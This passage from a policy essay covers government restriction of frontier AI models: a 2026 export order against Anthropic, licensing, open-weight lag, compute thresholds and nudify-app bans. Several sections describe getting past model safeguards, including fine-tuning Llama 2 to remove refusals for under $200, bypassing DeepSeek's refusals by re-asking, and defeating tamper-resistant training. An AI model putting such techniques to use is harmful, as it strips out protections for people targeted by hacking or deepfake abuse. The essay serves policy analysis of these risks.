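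Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its June statement, it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the June order did not meet that standard. The company also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, because it believes no safeguard can resist every attempt.

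### Whether the law allowed the June order

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items. BIS can send these letters quickly and without public consultation, and had previously used them for physical goods such as Nvidia's chips.

According to the Mondaq analysis, Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The analysis finds a factual basis for the second concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but reports no known precedent for applying that regulation to every foreigner worldwide.

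Another difficulty is that using a hosted model may not involve an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress had not passed by mid-November, would give BIS power over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that officials thought they needed a new law.

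No court has ruled on the question. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*) and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by cooperating than by suing. If they cooperate, the government's powers could remain untested in court for years.

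### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress accuses officials of de facto licensing because, without a licensing law, they now decide what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It sees the June order as an implicit threat to every other developer, and believes OpenAI had the order in mind when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

Whether this is really licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused. No company has publicly released a frontier model over the administration's objection. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as wanting to keep hackers away from the model. But a company that has seen a rival lose its best product on 90 minutes' notice would be unwise to treat a request from the same government as optional.

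Secrecy makes the problem worse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts the public still did not know in October, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, so the two sources are not independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

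Officials could favour some companies without intending to. When the White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a briefing in August, firms that were not invited had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A large company that knows the standard can prepare for it, while a small one that doesn't may spend months on the wrong tests.

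Deliberate favouritism is a greater danger. Conner imagines an administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election while refusing the Democrats. The case is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to publish the criteria for access, because a rejected applicant could then check its treatment against them.

Some criteria already exist in draft. After the June order, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

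- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, since Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could do the same work. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it would need to do its own scoring, because a developer has a reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

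### Allies and foreign staff

Frontier developers in the United States employ many foreigners, and the June order stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they had helped build. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The article warns that an order similar to the one affecting Anthropic could still apply to any laboratory's future models.

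Some restrictions on staff are reasonable. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can design a nerve agent may see dangerous information, and someone who can copy the weights could give them to a foreign government. The article proposes a published system for vetting foreigners according to how sensitive their access is. A Canadian who sells subscriptions would face fewer checks than one who manages the servers. American employees can steal weights too, so a sensible system would also vet them for the most sensitive jobs.

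Customers abroad have learned that they can lose access to an American model overnight. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and plan for that loss. A hospital or bank that takes the advice may choose a less capable model that it can run on its own computers, possibly a Chinese one. The restriction would then weaken American officials' influence over how people use AI.

Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' nationality. That might let it obey a similar order without shutting down the model for Americans. It would also make such an order easier to impose, because fewer American customers would complain.

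China has reportedly been studying limits on AI exports, and it already has some of the legal tools to impose them. In August 2020 it added speech synthesis and several other AI technologies to its list of exports that need a licence, along with the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses. If China and the United States both kept their best models at home, companies in the rest of the world would lose access to both countries' models.

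### Free speech

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the main precedents on software come from disputes over export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the requirement unlawfully restrained his speech before he could publish. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

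These cases help a developer that wants to publish weights more than a company that sells access to a model on its servers. Even for weights the comparison is imperfect, because programmers read source code and exchange ideas in it, but nobody can read billions of model weights that way. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what a program does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the code was partly speech.

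A rule against supplying exploits to unvetted customers would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The June order was much broader. It stopped foreigners in the United States from using Fable 5 to write a poem or a political speech because the model might also help a hacker. When a rule targets what software does, courts often apply a test that bars the government from restricting much more speech than it needs to. The argument against such a broad order would be even stronger for an image or video generator, since people use these tools to make satire, art and films.

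The order's focus on foreigners partly helps the government's legal case. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But foreigners living in the United States generally do, and so do Americans who want to work with colleagues in Canada. In 2010 the Court also upheld a ban on giving even peaceful advice to foreign terrorist groups, and it deferred considerably to the government's judgement about national security.

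Another problem with licensing is that officials could attach conditions to what a model says. The Center for American Progress cites President Trump's order against "woke AI" and fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before approving the model's release. It gives no evidence that this has happened. Such a demand would be hard to detect, because a company that wanted quick approval might comply without telling anyone.

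Two rulings on the Defense Department's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk suggest that a company challenging an export order could not be confident of winning. In August a federal judge in California found that the decision was retaliation for public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). The judge wrote, "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (quoted in Dent (2026), *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the department was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

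### Bills and court review

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a law. The Center for American Progress wants one that lets the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn the decision. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is closer to licensing. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part in a federal testing programme.

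Tam's *United States* describes other bills, from members of both parties, that would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None has become law. The November 2026 elections improved their prospects. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the next Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overturning a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

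Court review matters because companies currently have few ways to challenge an export order. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials ignored the evidence.

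A better system could draw on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. The Supreme Court held that a censor has to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. Congress could apply similar rules to frontier models. For example, officials could suspend a model for ten days, but would then have to show a judge that it added substantially to a grave danger.

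Judges don't usually know how to evaluate a jailbreak, and some of the evidence would be secret. But courts already hear technical cases with the help of experts, and American judges review secret surveillance requests in closed hearings. Speed is the larger problem, because Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and an ordinary lawsuit would hardly have begun in that time. A right to sue would therefore do little without a deadline for the court's decision.

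Australia plans to start with a law. Its government announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There is no draft yet, and the government has not said which models the law would cover. But parliament and the public will be able to debate the criteria before anyone applies them.

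### When a company stays away

A rule can reduce access even if nobody designed it to. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. The main dispute was over privacy law. Meta wanted to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and had paused that plan in June at the request of its Irish regulator.

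Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which it released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no right to use the versions that could interpret images, although they could use the smaller text-only ones. Meta repeated the exclusion in April 2025 for Llama 4, whose models all accepted images. People in the EU could still use products that other companies had built on these models, but only people and companies outside the EU could lawfully adapt Llama 4 themselves, for example to read X-rays.

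This is the clearest case in which access depended on whether a model was multimodal, and it had little to do with how dangerous the models were. European privacy law may still be justified, since people have an interest in what companies do with their photographs. It is unclear how much the law explains Meta's decision, because Britain's privacy rules were almost the same, yet Meta planned to release the models there. The company may have been waiting for clearer guidance from EU regulators or trying to pressure them.

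## Why widely available models are hard to restrict

Premise 5 is that governments can restrict a dangerous model even though the technology spreads. They can do this with hosted models, at least for a while. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed an export-control order by switching off two models on its own servers. No company could switch off an open-weight model this way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it.

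### After the weights are out

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a short recording. The company took the code offline early the next month, after finding that people were using it in unintended ways. By then others had the code and the weights, and they put copies back online. People also put copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 back online after the company Runway deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024.

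Old models also stay in circulation. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that helped develop the first Stable Diffusion in 2022, shows 69,003 downloads in a month for the earliest version. Newer generators make better pictures, but someone who wants to avoid modern safeguards may prefer an old one.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers, and they can fine-tune it to remove its trained refusals. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful test requests. According to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and standard tests often miss the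 change.

Some safeguards are so weak that nobody needs to remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task during testing, and that the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

A developer also can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it may never learn that someone broke its licence. If it finds a weakness and publishes a corrected version, people who want to misuse the model can keep using the old one.

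Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Reflection AI's Beam has about 500 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent that hardware, and the rental company could check who they are. Image generators are much smaller. The first Stable Diffusion runs on the kind of graphics card many people own for playing games, with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The hardware limit also weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

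### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were many years behind, governments could mostly ignore them and concentrate on a few companies with servers. The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first closed model that did as well as a given open one:

lag = D − T

Here D is the open model's release date, and T is the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in the comparison, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long an earlier advance took to spread, and an open model may take longer than that to match Fable 5.

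Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, based on its own index of general ability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

AISI measured hacking ability separately in July. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack involved 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests and the network had no staff or software trying to stop the attack.

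The cyber gap was smaller than it had been for most of 2025, when it was six to ten months. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The next major release, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggests that this may take some time. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but well behind the leading American models.

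These figures don't apply to pictures or video, which involve different models, data and tests. Some open-weight models can interpret media. M3, which the Shanghai company MiniMax released in June 2026, accepts text, images and video, according to Local AI Master. Epoch AI tested image interpretation with 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found open models about seven months behind.

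MiniMax also publishes the strongest open video generator, H3, which adds sound to its clips. Other open generators include LTX-2.5, which makes video with sound, and the Cosmos3 family, which makes images and video. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows people two results for the same request without naming the models and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes to Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the standard scale, a model rated d points higher should win a share of

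P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. In June, on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the best open model had 976 points and the closed leaders 1,211, so viewers would prefer a leader about 79% of the time. The open model also scored below a closed one from the previous September.

H3 came out the following month. By late August it had 1,184 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which covers clips that start from a picture. The leader, a closed model from March, had 1,191. The seven-point difference is within the margin of error and means that viewers would prefer the leader 51% of the time. For clips without sound, only one closed model, from May, scored higher than H3.

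The table compares these estimates. The three for video generation are calculated from the ratings and release dates that Artificial Analysis lists.

| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
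| Hacking ability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs (Epoch AI, September 2026) | Best open models | About 7 months |
| Video with sound from text (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) | LTX-2.3 Fast | At least 6 months |
| Video with sound from a picture (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) | MiniMax H3 | About 4 months |
| Silent video from a picture (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) | MiniMax H3 | About 2 months |

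Open video models would look much further behind closed ones if MiniMax had not released the weights of H3. In November, H3 still led the open models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, followed by Pika H3 Flex from October, while LTX-2.5 was about 220 points behind H3. Another new model, Hyperflow H3, came close to H3 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. The names of the Pika and Hyperflow models suggest that two other companies built on MiniMax's weights within three months of their release.

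In June, the best open model for still images scored 109 points below OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, so viewers would prefer OpenAI's picture about 65% of the time. Converting that gap into months would require the models' release dates. The ratings also reflect which picture people like, which has little to do with whether a model can turn a photo of a classmate into a fake nude, as open models could years ago.

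### What a few months can buy

A government that restricts a closed model delays the public's access until an open model catches up. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly people can protect themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model reveals a flaw in 100,000 computers, and that half of the computers still unrepaired get the repair every h months. The number left after t months is

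100,000 × 2^(−t/h)

For office laptops, h might be one month, so 6,250 would remain exposed after a lag of four months and about 780 after seven. For machines in hospitals and factories, which owners can't easily switch off, h might be six months, so about 63,000 would remain exposed after four months and 45,000 after seven. The same restriction would therefore protect most of the laptops but leave roughly half of the hospital and factory machines open to attack.

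The calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing in the meantime, but a published fix can show them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before the fixes reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Defenders therefore need to write a fix and finish distributing it within the window.

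Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a partial test of whether restricting a model gives defenders time. GLM-5.3 was available by September, and Epoch estimates that it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos. The restriction therefore seems to have given defenders at least five months. It might also have lengthened the lag behind closed models. The Decoder suggests distillation (training on a rival's outputs) as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, since a developer can't copy answers that the rival's filters block.

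A delay is enough when defenders can finish a specific job before it ends, such as repairing a browser. It helps much less against an ability that remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution. A vaccine against an unknown virus would probably take longer than four months to develop, so restricting only closed models would postpone that danger without removing it.

Restricting frontier models would hardly delay the making of fake nudes and cloned voices. If a government restricted the best hosted image generator, a teenager could still make fake nudes with an app built on an open model from 2022. A fraudster who phones someone's parents needs a voice good enough to convince a frightened listener on a bad line, which is a lower standard than beating the best closed model in a vote by listeners.

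### Compute thresholds and the first Stable Diffusion

Because governments can't recall weights, they need to identify dangerous models before release. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, is one way to pick them out. For a language model, a common estimate of the computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 5.4 × 10^24 operations. That is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far below the 10^26 that triggered reporting under Biden's revoked order of 2023.

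Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of that computation but scores 146 on Epoch's capability index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. A fixed threshold therefore excludes some models that are more capable than others it covers.

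Image generators fall much further below it. CompVis gives the training time for version 1 of Stable Diffusion as 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use, so the upper limit is

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic estimate assumes they ran at 30–40% of top speed. On that assumption, training Stable Diffusion took between 5 and 7 × 10^22 operations. The EU's threshold is 150 to 200 times higher, and the American one 1,500 to 2,000 times higher. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the training would have used only a sixtieth of the EU figure. Yet people have used Stable Diffusion and models derived from it to make sexual images of real women and children.

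A lower compute threshold would catch some harmful models that the EU's current one misses, along with many harmless ones, but it would still miss fine-tuning. Someone who spends ten hours on one A100 training a generator to imitate a particular woman uses at most about 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover students' homework.

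In its 2024 study, NTIA noted that many models that turn text into images or video need no more than ten billion parameters, and that a deepfake video can be made on a personal computer. It recommended using computation as a first filter, alongside factors such as what a model can do, how many people use it, and whether it handles text, images, genetic or biometric data.

Regulators can also set different compute thresholds for different types of model. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The first Stable Diffusion probably falls just short of that, though larger successors would not. Exceeding this lower threshold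 brings mainly paperwork, and open models are exempt from some of it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, which gives it some room to respond to dangers that can't be judged from the amount of computation.

### What people gain from open weights

Restricting open weights would also hurt legitimate users. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so its patients' X-rays never leave the building. It can fine-tune the model there and keep using it for years, because the developer cannot retire or change the hospital's copy. Some kinds of safety research require access to the weights, and AISI's own staff rely on them for this work.

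Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far as the others, but a small charity that wants to check its website for flaws may still prefer it. The low price also helps attackers, who can afford many more attempts.

Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told CNN that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models, which they can use to build their own cyber defences. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. There is less direct evidence of the economic benefit. Özcan and colleagues infer it partly from studies of open-source software, which is a different product.

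The hardest disagreement is whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. Both may be right about different victims, because Hugging Face employs engineers who can set up a model during an attack and few hospitals do.

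### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Developers could publish more models safely if they could build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The simplest approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering out text related to biological weapons and training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological weapons, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

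That result is strong but has two important limits. The models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so an attacker who finds the right article can ask for help with it. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model trained without material on software flaws would be poor at programming.

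Image developers have also tried filtering. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, they removed most sexual images from the training data. Users complained about the results, and within weeks the developers released a new version with a looser filter. Many people kept using version 1.5. Filtering is especially difficult for abuse images because a generator can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse material without having been trained on any, so the developer would have to remove one of the two from the training data.

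Another approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make safeguards hard to remove. During training, developers repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that it fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, even shuffling the training examples differently, could defeat defences of this kind. The developer has to anticipate every method an attacker might choose after seeing the weights.

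AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A safeguard that raises the cost of misuse from $200 to $200,000 would stop most stalkers and fraudsters but do little against a government or anyone willing to wait for a less careful developer to publish a similar model.

### Waiting, exempting and releasing in stages

NTIA advised officials to gather evidence and keep restriction in reserve. They would pick specific risks and, for each one, choose early warning signs, a level at which to act and a set of possible responses. They would watch closed models in particular, because open models will probably have similar capabilities later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". If evidence of danger grew strong enough, the government could require developers to offer a model only through their own servers, or require websites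 to stop distributing its weights. NTIA also stressed that other controls may work better, such as controls on the physical materials needed to build a weapon.

NTIA's advice to wait for evidence was sensible given the evidence available, but it depends on officials acting before open models catch up with closed ones. Biden's order requested the study in October 2023, and NTIA published it nine months later, in July 2024. By AISI's figures, an open model could now match a new closed one at hacking in less time than that. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the government decides in advance what evidence would trigger which response. NTIA recommended this, but also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

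The Trump administration's voluntary vetting framework covers only the most powerful closed models and exempts open ones, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that the exemption includes Chinese models. The exemption may be temporary. CNN describes open models as excluded "at least for now", and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

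One argument for the exemption is that closed models are ahead, so officials who test them learn what open models may do a few months later. Another is that Moonshot is unlikely to give an American spy agency an unreleased model, but anyone can test the weights once they are published, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was in place.

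Testing an open model is most useful before its weights are published, while the results can still change the decision to release it. After that, a test can only inform people, because the developer can't recall the weights. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, so early testing is more valuable for an open model, even one that is slightly less capable. Being able to review a model later doesn't help officials much if they learn of a jump in capability from the published weights. Exempting open models may also reward the riskier choice, because an American company could avoid a review by giving its model away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews for both kinds of model, which would also burden his company's cheaper competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that open models help security, and his company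 sells the chips that people run them on.

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that this is safe. A developer might offer a new model through its servers for six months, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if misuse has stayed low and the safeguards have survived serious attempts to remove them. A model with little hacking ability would skip most of the wait. This approach would preserve many of the benefits of openness and give defenders more time to prepare.

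The middle stages of a staged release are fragile because the weights can leak. When Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone leaked the weights within about a week. Developers also disagree about what is safe enough to release. Özcan and colleagues note that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. That matters more now that Chinese companies lead in open models. If only American and European developers released their models in stages, hackers could use Chinese models such as GLM or Kimi in the meantime, and many of the hospitals and banks waiting for a Western model would use them too.

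## Regulating uses and outputs instead of access

A government that cannot recall a model can still punish people for what they do with it. Much of the law on generated media leaves the model available and regulates the people who misuse it, the apps built for harmful purposes, the platforms that spread the results, or the generated files themselves.

Suppose a boy uploads a photograph of a girl in his class to a nudify app and posts the fake nude on a social network. The police can charge him under a criminal law. If the app is illegal, a regulator can fine its operator or order it offline. A takedown law sets a deadline for the social network to remove the picture after the girl reports it. A labelling law requires the app to mark the picture as AI-generated, so viewers can see that it is fake, but this doesn't stop them from sharing it.

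| Target | What the rule does | When it acts | Who escapes most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Makes creating or sharing the image a crime | After the image exists, though fear of punishment may prevent some | Anonymous users and people abroad |
| App | Forbids anyone to offer it | Before the image exists | Operators who hide or move |
| Platform | Requires removal | After someone reports the image | Private groups and small foreign sites |
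| File | Requires a mark that software can read | When the generator makes the image | Developers who ignore the rule |

### The person who makes or shares the image

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without the person's consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to create one, became illegal on 6 February 2026, according to Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator. The newer offence applies even if the image is never shared.

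The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, punishes people who knowingly publish real or generated intimate images without consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. An EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then sharing it publicly.

These laws work best when the offender is someone the victim knows. Most of the people South Korean police arrested for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers, and a school can often work out which pupil posted a picture. It is much harder for the police to catch a stranger who uses an anonymous account in another country.

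### Apps built to undress people

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale, supply and use of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a provider may not offer a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such images, video or audio. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* mentions software that detects abuse as one safeguard. A generator that refuses these requests can therefore stay on the market. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority said the ban "is not a strict prohibition" because it depends on what a system is for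 and how people use it (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

Adults can still use AI to make sexual images of people who have explicitly agreed. The ban also leaves out fictional characters and some artistic and medical uses. It protects only identifiable people, for example those who can be recognized by their face, name or location. A women's rights advocate told Soares that this could make it harder for victims to get protection.

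On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be gone. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that people could still reach most of the biggest sites from at least two EU countries. Researchers had tested the ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it, and five supplied a nude for free, according to Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026). Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually next to a checkbox.

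One day is too short to judge the ban, but Austria had not named an authority to enforce it, and Soares had reported in June that many national authorities lacked the necessary powers. The fine itself is large enough. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole trade was worth up to $36 million a year, so the maximum fine would ruin almost any operator that a regulator could find and force to pay.

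Regulators may have more success with the companies these sites depend on. Eight of the ten let users log in with a Google account, all ten used the web services company Cloudflare, and at least five accepted a mainstream payment method such as Visa or PayPal. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study with similar findings about 38 sexual deepfake sites. An operator who loses card payments can ask for cryptocurrency instead, but a 14-year-old is less likely to have any. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudify apps from spreading through their services.

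Prosecutors can also seize a site's web address. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that a New York district attorney took over 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people in September 2026. American prosecutors have an advantage here because a US company runs the registry for addresses ending in .com.

Britain is moving in the same direction as the EU. In December 2025 its government announced that it would make creating or supplying a nudification tool a crime. But a national ban covers only part of the audience. The ten sites in the EU test had more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU, so even perfect enforcement in the EU would leave about five-sixths of the visits unaffected.

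### Platforms and takedown deadlines

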